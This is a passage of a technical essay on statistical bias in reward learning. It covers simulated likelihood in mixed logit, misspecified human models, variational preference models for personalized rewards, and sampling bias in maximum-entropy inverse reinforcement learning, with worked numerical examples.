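A change of scale leaves rankings intact, so the robot's learned reward still favours the faster route. For tasks with many steps, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the condition that two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically if and only if they differ by no more than a positive factor and two kinds of rearrangement. One adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. The other moves reward between the outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

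The ranking can change when some features are noisier than others. Suppose people value a minute saved at 1.0 and a unit of energy saved at 0.9, and they compare routes that differ in only one of these at a time. The program estimates the minutes by simulation, with $v = 0.25$, and computes the energy exactly. The fitted weight on minutes falls to 0.82, while the weight on energy stays at 0.9. People would rather save a minute than a unit of energy, but a robot trained on the learned reward would save the energy.

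Unequal noise across options can have the same effect. Suppose people compare options X and Y with a third option, and the true score differences are 1.00 for X and 1.03 for Y. If the score of X has independent noise with $v = 0.25$ and the score of Y has none, the fitted difference for X rises to 1.06 and overtakes Y. With equal noise, both would rise and Y would stay ahead. This kind of reversal happens only when the true differences are close, with a gap smaller than the difference between the two shifts.

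Correlated features are more worrying. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* describes how, in linear regression, noise in one predictor shrinks that predictor's coefficient and tends to bias the coefficients of others, more severely as the noise grows.

The problem this 2025 paper describes could affect a chatbot's reward. Suppose people care only about how helpful an answer is, longer answers tend to be more helpful (a correlation of 0.8), and the program's estimate of helpfulness has a noise variance equal to a quarter of the true variance. Linear regression then gives helpfulness a weight of 0.59 instead of 1, and length a weight of 0.33 instead of 0. Length gets a positive weight because it carries some information about helpfulness that the noisy estimate misses. Training a chatbot on this reward would encourage padded answers.

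The inverse information matrix in the shift formula accounts for this effect because it combines the slopes of correlated features. Stefanski and Carroll found a similar problem with hypothesis tests in logistic regression. If a noisy risk factor is unevenly distributed between two treatment groups, the usual test will too often find a treatment effect that does not exist.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study errors in the features used by the Bradley-Terry model. Their learner cannot observe the state directly, so it infers the state with an imperfect learned model and computes the features from the inferred state. Part of their bound on the reward error goes to zero as human comparisons accumulate, but the part due to the imperfect model remains. Because the bound is an upper limit, it does not give the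 direction of the error.

### Sensitivity to errors in the human model

Nested bias is one of many reasons a fitted choice model may not match real people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much error such mismatches cause in the inferred reward in general. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average gap between the log probabilities that the true and assumed models give to a person's actions. They measured the error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

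Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by changing the action probabilities only in tiny windows around the actions in the dataset. In the paper's example, a person with a reward parameter near 0 greatly overvalues a narrow range of actions around 1. The learner observes one action at 1 and infers a parameter near 1. They think a person's quirks are unlikely to coincide with the dataset in this way in practice.

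The paper's second theorem is more encouraging. It limits the expected squared error to at most $2/c$ times the divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The theorem requires a unique best-fitting reward. It also requires the log probability of every action to curve downward in the reward parameters by at least $c$, under both the true and the assumed model. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further. A small grid task in the paper violates this condition because going up is optimal when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

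For a single Bradley-Terry score gap, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the gap grows, so its lower bound $c$ is positive only if the gap is bounded. If gaps stay between −3 and 3, $c$ is 0.045 and $2/c$ is about 44. The guarantee is then weak, since even a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.67 in the gap.

The experiments gave better results than the guarantee requires. In three grid worlds, a simulated person either underestimated how often moves go wrong or cared too little about the future. In three versions of the game Lunar Lander, the simulated player misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning to play. In both settings, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The team then collected games from ten people, trained a program to imitate them, and moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards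 the imitation. The reward error fell as the model improved.

These experiments are good evidence that moderate, natural errors need not be catastrophic. But each inferred a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so none could show one feature's weight overtaking another's. The last experiment also used an imitation of ten people's pooled play as its "true" human.

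The second theorem also doesn't apply directly to nested bias, because it compares proper probability models, in which the probabilities of all possible choices sum to 1. In the running example with two inner draws, the expected logarithm of the recorded choice's estimated probability corresponds to a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.5. By symmetry, the same is true of the rejected choice, so the two sum to about 0.9 instead of 1. This shortfall can vary with the reward.

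Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic about learning from demonstrations, concluding that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the reward. They call the curvature condition opaque and point out that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward. They also object to measuring damage by the distance between parameters. In the robot example, the true weights are 1.0 for minutes and 0.9 for energy. Halving both gives a squared error of 0.45 but changes no ranking, while lowering only the first to 0.82 gives a squared error of 0.03 and reverses a preference. Their own measure first removes differences of scale and rearrangements of the reward that leave rankings unchanged, so it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all behaviour alike.

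That objection is sound, so a small parameter error in Hong and colleagues' sense does not guarantee a correct ranking. The more pessimistic conclusion, though, concerns the worst case over a broad class of rewards and errors. Nested bias has a known form and shrinks as $M$ grows, so the shift formula can often give a more specific answer. Where very different rewards predict nearly the same behaviour, the information is close to zero and even a small bias can move the fitted reward a long way. For example, score gaps of 4 and 5 predict choice probabilities of 98.2% and 99.3%, so a slight tilt in the log-likelihood is enough to move the fitted gap from one to the other.

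## Preferences that differ between people: evidence from simulated choice models

If the shift formula is right, a fit with too few inner samples makes people look more alike than they are. Economists have been checking this the longest. They use models in which tastes vary from person to person to predict which products people will buy and how much travellers would pay to save an hour, and they usually fit these models by random sampling.

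### The mixed logit model

The mixed logit model averages the Boltzmann probability over a distribution of tastes, which are the weights people give to attributes such as cost and travel time. Researchers usually assume that each weight is normally distributed across people, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, called the taste spread. Fitting the model means estimating $\mu$ and $s$.

If $L(y_{it} \mid \beta)$ is the Boltzmann probability, given weights $\beta$, of the choice that person $i$ made on occasion $t$, the probability of everything that person chose is

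$$P_i(\mu, s) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\prod_t L(y_{it} \mid \beta)\Big]$$

The product is inside the average because the same tastes lie behind all of one person's choices.

Maximum simulated likelihood replaces this average with $M$ random draws and looks for the $\mu$ and $s$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_t L(y_{it} \mid \mu + s\,z_{im})\right)$$

The $z_{im}$ are standard normal random numbers. The program draws them once and keeps them for the whole fit, so the objective changes smoothly as $\mu$ and $s$ change. Train (2003), in *Simulation-Assisted Estimation*, describes the common practice of inserting the simulated probabilities into the log-likelihood as if they were exact. Bastin and Cirillo (2010), in *Reducing simulation bias in mixed logit model estimation*, note that the logarithm makes the resulting estimates inconsistent for any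 fixed number of draws, so they converge to the wrong values as the number of people grows.

Researchers often use few draws. The software package described in *logitr* (2022) uses 50 per person by default. *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, a study of how people value states of health, used 250 and called that commonplace.

### Two choices per person

A small example shows how badly an estimate of how much tastes vary can go wrong. Suppose everyone chooses twice between A and B. Half the people value A at 2 points more than B, and half value it at 2 points less. Each person chooses their preferred option with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, so the chance of choosing the same option twice is $0.881^2 + 0.119^2$, or 79%. If everyone were indifferent, it would be 50%. The gap between 79% and 50% is the only sign in the data that tastes differ, since A gets half of all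 choices in both cases.

The program knows that tastes are $+s$ or $-s$ with equal chance, and has to find $s$. Write $p = \sigma(s)$ and $q = 1 - p$. Someone who chooses A twice does so with probability $p^2$ if their taste is $+s$ and $q^2$ if it is $-s$. Someone who switches does so with probability $pq$ in both cases, so sampling causes no error for them. With a very large number of people, the exact log-likelihood per person is

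$$0.79 \log\frac{p^2+q^2}{2} + 0.21 \log(pq)$$

It peaks where $p^2 + q^2 = 0.79$, which gives the correct answer, $s = 2$.

With one draw, the program uses $p^2$ or $q^2$ with equal chance for a person who repeats a choice. The expected logarithm is $\tfrac12 \log p^2 + \tfrac12 \log q^2 = \log(pq)$, the same as for a person who switches. The whole objective is therefore $\log(pq)$, which is largest when $p = q = \tfrac12$, so the fitted spread is exactly 0.

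**Two draws.** Half the time the program draws one taste of each kind and gets the right average. The other half, it draws the same taste twice and is no better off than with one draw. The objective becomes

$$0.395 \log\frac{p^2+q^2}{2} + 0.605 \log(pq)$$

This is the exact log-likelihood for a population in which only 39.5% of people repeat their choice. Choosing at random would produce 50%, so the closest the model can get is $s = 0$. No data could change this, because even if everyone chose the same option twice, the first coefficient would only reach 0.5 and the fitted spread would still be 0.

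**Three draws.** The draws now include both tastes three-quarters of the time. With $x = pq$, the objective is, apart from a constant,

$$0.4075 \log x + 0.29625 \log(2 - 8x + 9x^2)$$

Setting its slope to zero gives $9x^2 - 5.63x + 0.815 = 0$. The solutions are $x = 0.2275$ and $x = 0.398$, but the second is impossible because $pq$ can't exceed 0.25. So $p = 0.65$ and the fitted spread is 0.62, less than a third of the true value.

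| Independent draws per person | Fitted taste spread | Predicted share choosing the same option twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 55% |
| 4 | 1.28 | 66% |
| 5 | 1.59 | 72% |
| 10 | 1.94 | 78% |
| Exact average | 2.00 | 79% |

With one or two draws, the program fits people's disagreement as noise. The result is a model in which everybody is indifferent and answers at random, when in fact everybody has a clear preference. The predicted share of choices for A is 50% in every row, so checking that share would not reveal the problem.

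Ten draws look adequate in the table, but only because the true spread is large. If $S$ is the share of people who repeat their choice, the slope of the objective at zero spread, taken with respect to $x$, is $4 - 8S(1 - 1/M)$. The fit moves away from zero only when this is negative, that is, when

$$S > \frac{M}{2(M-1)}$$

With ten draws, the threshold is 55.6%, which corresponds to a true spread of $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the true spread is smaller, the fitted value is exactly 0, however many people take part. With 50 draws, the threshold corresponds to a true spread of 0.29.

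The estimated average taste can shrink too. Suppose half the people value A at 4 points more than B and half are indifferent, for an average of 2. A program that uses one draw per person again finds no spread, so it fits a single taste to everyone. Since 74% of choices went to A, it estimates that taste at 1.05. In a logit model, the expected log-likelihood with one draw is always highest when there is no spread, because the log-likelihood is concave in the tastes and any spread around the mean lowers it.

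Two draws would give an exact average, and a fitted spread of 2, if the program always drew one taste of each kind. But independent draws often contain more of one kind than the other. Many econometricians therefore use Halton or Sobol sequences, whose points are constructed to cover the range of tastes evenly. The thresholds above do not apply to these sequences, and the bias is usually smaller.

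### Travel choices and the value of time

Bastin and Cirillo measured the effect using independent draws. In their artificial data, people chose among five options described by five attributes, and each attribute's weight had a true mean of 0.5 and spread of 1. They varied the number of people from 1,000 to 4,000 and the number of draws per person from 500 to 2,000, and fitted each model ten times with different random numbers. They treated the estimates from a fit with 10,000 draws as the correct answer.

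The reported bias is a single number, the length of the vector of errors in all the parameters. When each person made one choice, it was 0.094 with 1,000 people and 500 draws, and 0.018 with 2,000 people and 2,000 draws. If the errors were equal across the five means and five standard deviations, a bias of 0.094 would mean an error of about 0.03 in each, which is small next to a spread of 1. When each person made ten choices, the bias was larger, from 0.034 to 0.196.

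The bias should be larger with more choices per person, because few randomly drawn tastes would plausibly produce a given record of ten choices, so most draws contribute almost nothing to the average. If one draw in 50 fits a person's record and the rest contribute nothing, the relative variance is 49, and with 500 draws that person's estimated log-likelihood is too low by about 0.05 on average.

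The largest bias, 0.297, came from 4,000 people making one choice each, with 500 draws. Bastin and Cirillo take this as a sign that the bias matters more in large samples. It does matter more relative to the standard error, but the theory gives no reason to expect the bias itself to triple. The mean squared error was also unusually high here, so a few outliers among the ten fits may have caused the large bias.

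These figures are vector lengths, so they give the size of the error but not its direction. The application to real travel data is more informative. It uses Mobidrive, a six-week travel diary kept by people in Karlsruhe, Germany, in 1999, to model whether they drove, rode as a passenger, took public transport, walked or cycled. The weights on time and cost varied between people. Dividing the time weight by the cost weight gives the value of time, the amount a person would pay to save an hour. The table shows how the value of time varied across the population, in German marks per hour.

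| Tours in the data | Draws | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 6.43 | 12.59 | 19.78 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 1.31 | 10.50 | 23.45 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 3.93 | 21.26 | 45.91 |
| 4,000 | 10,000 | 2.32 | 19.86 | 44.63 |

With 2,000 tours, the distance between the quartiles of the value of time was 13.4 marks with fewer draws and 22.1 with more. Using fewer draws made people look much more alike, as the example predicts. With 4,000 tours, the distances were nearly the same, at 42.0 and 42.3. The median was too high in both cases. These results support the prediction only weakly, because there are just two comparisons and the value of time is a ratio of two varying weights, so its spread need not narrow when theirs does.

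The log-likelihood rose with more draws, as expected. Bastin and Cirillo recomputed the log-likelihood of each solution fitted to 4,000 tours, using fresh draws. The average per unit of data (one person's week of travel) was −3.299 with 500 draws, −3.290 with 1,000 and −3.280 with 2,000. They estimated that nested bias accounted for −0.0108, −0.0062 and −0.0037 of these values, so it nearly halved each time the number of draws doubled. The full diary has 674 such weeks, so the bias at 500 draws totals about 7 log-likelihood points, enough to affect a comparison between two models.

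Fresh draws were necessary because of a second error, which Bastin and Cirillo call optimisation bias. Using the same random numbers for the whole fit lets the parameters adapt partly to chance patterns in those numbers. This raises the maximized log-likelihood, whereas nested bias lowers it. In their smaller samples, optimisation bias was larger than nested bias, and they could not draw any conclusions about nested bias in the fit to 1,000 tours.

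Predictions about the whole population barely changed with the number of draws. The model fitted to 2,000 tours with 2,000 draws was used to predict which of five modes of transport people chose for the remaining 2,000 tours. Its predicted shares were within 0.8 percentage points of those from 10,000 draws. This matches the example, where A's predicted share stays right while the estimated spread of tastes is wrong.

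### How many draws are enough

Czajkowski and Budzinski (2019), in *Simulation error in maximum likelihood estimation of discrete choice models*, ran a much larger study. They created artificial datasets with 400 to 1,200 people, each making 4 to 12 choices between options with 5 or 10 attributes. They fitted the mixed logit model with 100 to 1,000,000 draws, repeated each fit up to 1,000 times, and compared four kinds of draws. Sobol draws did best, but reaching the desired precision still took more than 2,000 of them in some settings with 5 attributes and more than 20,000 in some with 10.

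Czajkowski and Budzinski measure error by how much two estimates differ when a researcher fits the same data again with different random numbers. The difference should be less than a set tolerance with 95% probability. According to slides on their study, keeping it below 5% with 5 attributes took 1,230 draws for 400 people making four choices each, and 575 draws for 1,200 people making twelve each. Keeping it below 1% took roughly nine times as many. They recommend at least 1,000 draws.

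The spreads of people's tastes were the hardest parameters to estimate. In a regression over all the settings, the tolerance for a standard deviation was more than four times the tolerance for a mean. This fits the example, where the spread is the parameter that depends most on the inner average.

But the tolerance mostly reflects random scatter between fits. In the same regression, doubling the number of draws reduced the tolerance by about a third, which is closer to the 29% expected for scatter from independent draws than to the 50% expected for a bias proportional to $1/M$. The study therefore shows that taste spreads are sensitive to the number of draws, but not that they come out too small. According to the slides, results were similar when the comparison was with fits that used 1,000,000 draws, which would have exposed a bias much larger than the scatter.

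### A bias that more draws did not remove

In *Biases in the Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation of the Mixed Logit Model*, Jumamyradov, Munkin and colleagues (2024) studied a version of mixed logit in which unobserved influences on different options can be correlated. They compared the estimates with the true values behind their artificial data and found significant biases in several parameters, which the example does not predict. The biases were worst when the true variance was small and the correlation strong. In some cases the marginal effects, which measure how much a change in an attribute changes the choice probabilities, were off by 12%.

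These biases hardly changed when the number of Halton draws rose from 250 to 500 and then to 1,000. Some estimates of the spread were also too large. A referee for Jumamyradov and colleagues pointed to an estimate of 0.569, with a standard error of 0.023, for a parameter whose true value was 0.5. The matching estimates in the results tables of *Biases in the Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation of the Mixed Logit Model* are 0.662 for 500 draws and 0.566 for 1,000.

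This error does not match the $1/M$ bias of the shift formula, because it stays the same when $M$ quadruples and has the opposite sign. The referee noted that the result conflicts with earlier studies and asked what might explain it. The data may contain little information about a small variance combined with a strong correlation, which would make the estimates poor even with exact probabilities. Chiou and Walker show in *Masking Identification of Discrete Choice Models under Simulation Methods* that using few draws can hide this kind of weakness. Fitting the same data with exact numerical integration would show whether the error comes from the simulation or from the data.

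Two 2026 papers on rational inattention, the theory that people choose with limited information because attention takes effort, include smaller checks. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* evaluates the simulated log-likelihood at the true parameters, so fitting doesn't affect the result. Across 100 datasets of 200 people, doubling one of the three numbers of draws raised the average log-likelihood by 0.0004 to 0.0012 per person. The change is in the predicted direction but tiny, because the starting numbers were already 30, 400 and 800.

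*Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) starts from far fewer draws. The price coefficient rose from 1.50 with 32 draws for the population and 64 for consumers' beliefs to 1.76 with 512 and 1,024. Too few draws thus made people look about 15% less sensitive to price, much as the average taste shrinks from 2 to 1.05 in the example above. But the rise was not steady, since the coefficient was 1.79 at half the larger number of draws, and each figure comes from a single set of draws.

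The studies confirm that too few draws lower the log-likelihood. The evidence that too few draws also narrow the fitted taste spread is weaker, because only the value-of-time figures show it directly, and only in one of two cases. Most of these studies used hundreds or thousands of draws, where the example predicts a small effect, but machine-learning methods often use far fewer.

### Reward models with a latent variable for each user

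A standard reward model treats disagreement between users "as noise rather than as evidence of different user objectives" (*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, 2026). Several recent methods instead give each user a personal reward. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists methods that combine a few shared reward functions, sort users into types, or describe each user's tastes with a latent variable (an unobserved list of numbers).

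The best-known latent-variable method is variational preference learning, or VPL, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has the same structure as mixed logit, with a neural network in place of the weighted attributes, but its training is different. An encoder network reads some of a user's past comparisons and outputs a normal distribution $q(z)$ over that user's latent variable $z$. A decoder network then scores answers given $z$. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the training objective for each user as

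$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log \sigma(r(y_w, z) - r(y_l, z))\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the user preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $p(z)$ is the prior, a standard normal distribution that represents the whole population. The last term penalizes the encoder when its output differs from the prior. That term's weight, $\beta$, is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.

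In this objective the average over $z$ is outside the logarithm, so VPL has no nested bias relative to its own objective, even with one draw. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025), which reimplements VPL as a baseline, describes sampling a latent vector from $q$ during training and using the mean of $q$ for evaluation.

However, the objective differs from the log-likelihood. If the penalty has its full weight and the first term sums over all of a user's comparisons, the objective is a variational lower bound. It is lower than the exact log-likelihood by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $q$ and the true posterior, which is the distribution of $z$ that Bayes' rule gives for that user. Like nested bias, this gap lowers the objective by an amount that varies between rewards. Improving the encoder reduces the gap, but taking more draws of $z$ does not.

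The two-choice example shows the connection. Suppose the encoder ignores the data and always returns the prior, $+s$ or $-s$ with equal chance. The penalty is zero, and the bound is $\log(pq)$ for everyone. That is exactly the objective of simulated likelihood with one draw, so the fitted spread is 0. Now suppose the encoder gives a probability of 80% to the right taste when someone repeats a choice, and 50% to each when someone switches. The bound is then largest at

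$$p = \frac{0.21 + 2 \times 0.79 \times 0.8}{2} = 0.737$$

This corresponds to a spread of 1.03. Only an encoder that gives the correct 98% recovers the true spread of 2. An encoder whose estimates for individual users are too uncertain thus makes the population look more uniform, as too few draws do.

### Collapse to a single reward

Kim and Kim found that VPL can lose the differences between users entirely, a failure known as posterior collapse. They trained it with two language models, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, on data from simulated users who each cared about one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness or honesty. GPT-4's ratings determined which answer each user preferred. They detected collapse by counting the dimensions of the latent variable that changed noticeably from user to user.

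With four types of user, that count was zero in every setting Kim and Kim tried. The smaller model predicted 57.03% of preferences correctly, compared with 57.07% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which has a single reward for everyone. Their method trains the encoder to give mirror-image outputs for a user and an imaginary opposite whose choices are all reversed. It reached 61.56%, so the data contained usable differences between users.

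On simpler data about pets, where two types of user disagreed only about cats and dogs, the smaller model with VPL was right 99.67% of the time, compared with 57.48% for the Bradley-Terry model. On the harder data with two types of user, VPL's latent variable was active in some settings but accuracy was hardly better than Bradley-Terry's, so a latent variable that responds to users does not necessarily improve predictions.

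The outcome resembles the example with one or two draws, but the cause is probably not a shortage of samples. Kim and Kim used penalty weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, so the pull towards the prior was very weak and the objective was no longer a lower bound on the log-likelihood. With two types of user, both language models collapsed at the smallest weight but not at the middle one, the reverse of what a strong pull would produce. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy feedback, the difficulty of compressing a user's text comparisons into a short vector, and a decoder that can fit the data well enough without the latent variable.

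Other recent systems use the same design. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) gives each user a latent vector and an approximate posterior of this type. *VISTA* (2026), which infers users' values from a few survey answers, calls collapse a known limitation of VPL and adopts Kim and Kim's mirror-image training. It also holds the decoder fixed and adjusts each user's latent mean for another 100 steps, because an encoder shared by the whole population may describe some individuals poorly. In the example, this adjustment is meant to move the encoder's 80% closer to 98%.

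Schmidt (2026), in *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation*, compared variational training with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the exact posterior, in a setting closer to economics. In her simulations, the variational method predicted purchases slightly less well but ran much faster. She compared the accuracy of predictions, which can be accurate even when the estimated spread of tastes is wrong.

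MixDPO takes its 16 draws inside the logarithm, which makes it closer to classical mixed logit and directly subject to nested bias. If the relative variance of a draw were 0.36, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the log-likelihood would be too low by about 0.011 per comparison. This bias is small, but it is zero for a model in which preference strength does not vary, so it unfairly favors such a model.

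## Demonstrations: estimating the normalizer over everything the person could have done

Mixed logit uses samples to estimate the probability of a choice, whereas learning from demonstrations usually uses them to estimate the normalizer. The bias therefore has the opposite sign and makes the demonstrations look too probable. It is also harder to limit, because fitting can raise a reward indefinitely if the samples never include the behaviour that earns it.

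### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from demonstrations of a task. Its best-known probabilistic version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, comes from a 2008 paper by Brian Ziebart and colleagues. It applies the Boltzmann model, with $\beta = 1$, to whole behaviours. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of a behaviour $\tau$ and $Z$ is the normalizer, then

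$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}$$

The name refers to a different way of deriving this formula. Suppose a program describes each behaviour by a few features, such as distance travelled and number of collisions. Many probability distributions over behaviours have the same average features as the demonstrations, and the method picks the most random one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations.

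Each demonstration adds $R(\tau) - \log Z$ to the log-likelihood. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient equals the total features of the demonstrations minus the totals expected under the current reward. If people collide less often than the model predicts, fitting lowers the weight on collisions.

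Small problems need no sampling, because many possible behaviours pass through the same states. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a recursion that adds up all the behaviours reaching each state and carries only the total forward. On a grid of 100 squares, summing over the 1.1 trillion behaviours in the earlier 20-step example takes about 8,000 additions and gives an exact result. A robot arm has continuous joint angles and often touches objects whose physics nobody has modelled, so the program can't use the recursion and has to sample.

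### Guided cost learning, step by step

Guided cost learning is the standard sampling method. In control engineering, a cost is a negative reward. The method uses a proposal policy, which is a controller that the program can run to generate behaviours, and repeats five steps.

1. Run the proposal policy and record $M$ behaviours. The first proposal either moves at random or roughly imitates the demonstrations.
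2. Give each behaviour the weight $e^{R(\tau)}/q(\tau)$, where $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the proposal produces it. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that the proposal produces some behaviours more often than others. This is importance sampling.
3. Average the weights to get $\hat Z$, the estimate of the normalizer.
4. Change the reward to increase the demonstrations' average reward minus $\log \hat Z$. This raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the sampled behaviours, most of all those with large weights.
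5. Train the proposal policy to earn more of the new reward while staying as random as possible, then return to step 1.

Finn and colleagues keep the samples from earlier rounds, so they replace $q$ in step 2 with the average density of all the proposals used so far. The estimate $\hat Z$ is right on average for any $M$, as long as the proposal can produce every behaviour, but taking its logarithm in step 4 introduces bias.

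### An example with ten behaviours

Suppose a person can choose among ten behaviours. One, the favoured behaviour, has reward 2, and the other nine have reward 0. The normalizer is $e^2 + 9 = 16.39$, so the person picks the favoured behaviour 45% of the time. The program is given the nine zero rewards and has to infer the tenth, $\theta$. Its proposal is uniform, so each sample is the favoured behaviour with probability 0.1.

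If a batch of $M$ samples contains the favoured behaviour $k$ times, the estimated normalizer is

$$\hat Z = 10 \times \frac{k\,e^{\theta} + M - k}{M}$$

With five samples and $\theta = 2$, the batch does not include the favoured behaviour 59% of the time, and $\hat Z$ is then 10. A third of the time the batch includes it once, and $\hat Z$ is 22.8. Larger values are rare. The average of $\hat Z$ is 16.39, the correct value, but the average of $\log \hat Z$ is 2.68 instead of 2.80. Each demonstration therefore appears about 12% more probable than it is.

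The bias affects the fitted reward because it grows with $\theta$. The relative variance of one draw is

$$9\left(\frac{e^{\theta} - 1}{e^{\theta} + 9}\right)^2$$

which is 1.37 at $\theta = 2$. The log-likelihood per demonstration is too high by half of this divided by $M$, or $0.68/M$, and the slope of that error is $0.965/M$. Dividing the slope by the information, $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.248$, as the shift formula requires, gives a shift of $3.9/M$. With 20 samples, the fitted reward should be about 2.2.

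The table compares the formula with the exact result when the program draws a fresh batch for every update and has very many demonstrations. The last column gives how often a person with the fitted reward would pick the favoured behaviour, calculated with the exact normalizer.

| Samples per batch | Batches with the favoured behaviour | Fitted reward by the formula | Exact fitted reward | Implied share of choices |
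|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 2.78 | No limit | 100% |
| 6 | 47% | 2.65 | 4.68 | 92% |
| 10 | 65% | 2.39 | 2.67 | 62% |
| 20 | 88% | 2.19 | 2.24 | 51% |
| 100 | >99.9% | 2.04 | 2.04 | 46% |

The model ranks the behaviours correctly in every row, but its reward scale is wrong. At six samples, it predicts that people nearly always do something they actually do less than half the time. The formula does not predict this error, since it gives a fitted reward of 2.65.

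### When the fitted reward has no limit

If a batch misses the favoured behaviour, $\hat Z = 10$ for every $\theta$, so raising $\theta$ always increases the estimated likelihood of the demonstrations. Only batches that contain the favoured behaviour limit how large the inferred $\theta$ becomes.

To find out when they are enough, take the slope of the expected objective. With $p = 0.45$ as the share of demonstrations that show the favoured behaviour, it is

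$$p - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k\,e^{\theta}}{k\,e^{\theta} + M - k}\right]$$

The fraction is the favoured behaviour's share of the total weight in the batch. *X-MEN* (2022) derives the general form of this term, a ratio of two sampled averages. The fraction is 0 when $k = 0$ and rises towards 1 as $\theta$ grows when $k$ is at least 1. As $\theta$ grows, its expected value therefore approaches the chance that the batch contains the favoured behaviour, which is $1 - 0.9^M$. The slope falls towards $p - (1 - 0.9^M)$ but never below it.

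If $1 - 0.9^M$ is less than $p$, the slope is positive everywhere and the fitted reward keeps growing. With five samples, the chance is 41% and the person's share is 45%, so there is no maximum. With six, the chance is 47% and there is one, but it is far too high. For a proposal that draws the favoured behaviour with probability $q$, a finite answer requires

$$1 - (1-q)^M > p$$

If the proposal produced the favoured behaviour only once in a thousand samples and people still chose it 45% of the time, the program would need 600 samples per batch just to have a maximum.

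When the whole fit reuses one set of samples, the error depends on which samples were drawn. With 20 stored samples, the favoured behaviour appears twice in 29% of cases, and the fit returns exactly 2. It appears once in 27% of cases, which gives 2.75, and three times in 19%, which gives 1.54. In 12% of cases it never appears, and the fitted reward has no limit. In the rest it appears more than three times, which gives a reward below 1.54. Collecting more demonstrations does not help, because they all share the same estimate of the normalizer.

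Real behaviours are continuous, so no sampled movement exactly matches a demonstrated one. Whether the samples constrain the reward then depends on how flexible the reward function is. A weighted sum of three features cannot raise the reward of a demonstration without also raising it for samples with similar features, whereas a neural network can raise it for the demonstrations alone. Finn and colleagues used networks with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters and had this problem when batches were small. They report that the objective "can become unbounded and frequently does in practice" unless they add the demonstrations to the samples.

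### Adding demonstrations to the samples

Suppose the program in the example adds each demonstration to the batch used to estimate that demonstration's normalizer. The batch then contains the favoured behaviour whenever the demonstration is that behaviour. With five uniform samples, the chance that a batch contains the favoured behaviour rises from 41% to $0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.41$, or 68%. This chance can never be lower than $p$, so the fitted reward is always finite.

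The remaining bias depends on how the program weights the added demonstration. Guided cost learning treats the batch as drawn from a mixture of the proposal and the person's distribution, and divides by the density of that mixture. With one demonstration and five uniform samples, the fitted reward is 2.53, which is finite but still too high. With one demonstration and 20 uniform samples, it is 2.17, compared with 2.24 without the demonstration. Adding one demonstration keeps the fitted reward from growing without limit but removes little of the ordinary bias.

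Including a larger share of demonstrations among the samples has a larger effect. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which half the samples are demonstrations. With five demonstrations and five uniform samples, the fitted reward in the example is about 2.1, compared with 2.67 for ten uniform samples. This assumes we already know how likely the person is to produce each behaviour, which is what the program is meant to learn. In practice, guided cost learning fits a normal distribution to the demonstrations and uses its density.

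There is a way to add the demonstration that leaves no bias at all. *IR³* (2026) considers a set with one behaviour from an expert and $K$ from a baseline policy, and asks which one is the expert's. The paper proves that the answer does not depend on the normalizer. With a uniform baseline, the probability that item $i$ is the expert's is

$$\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

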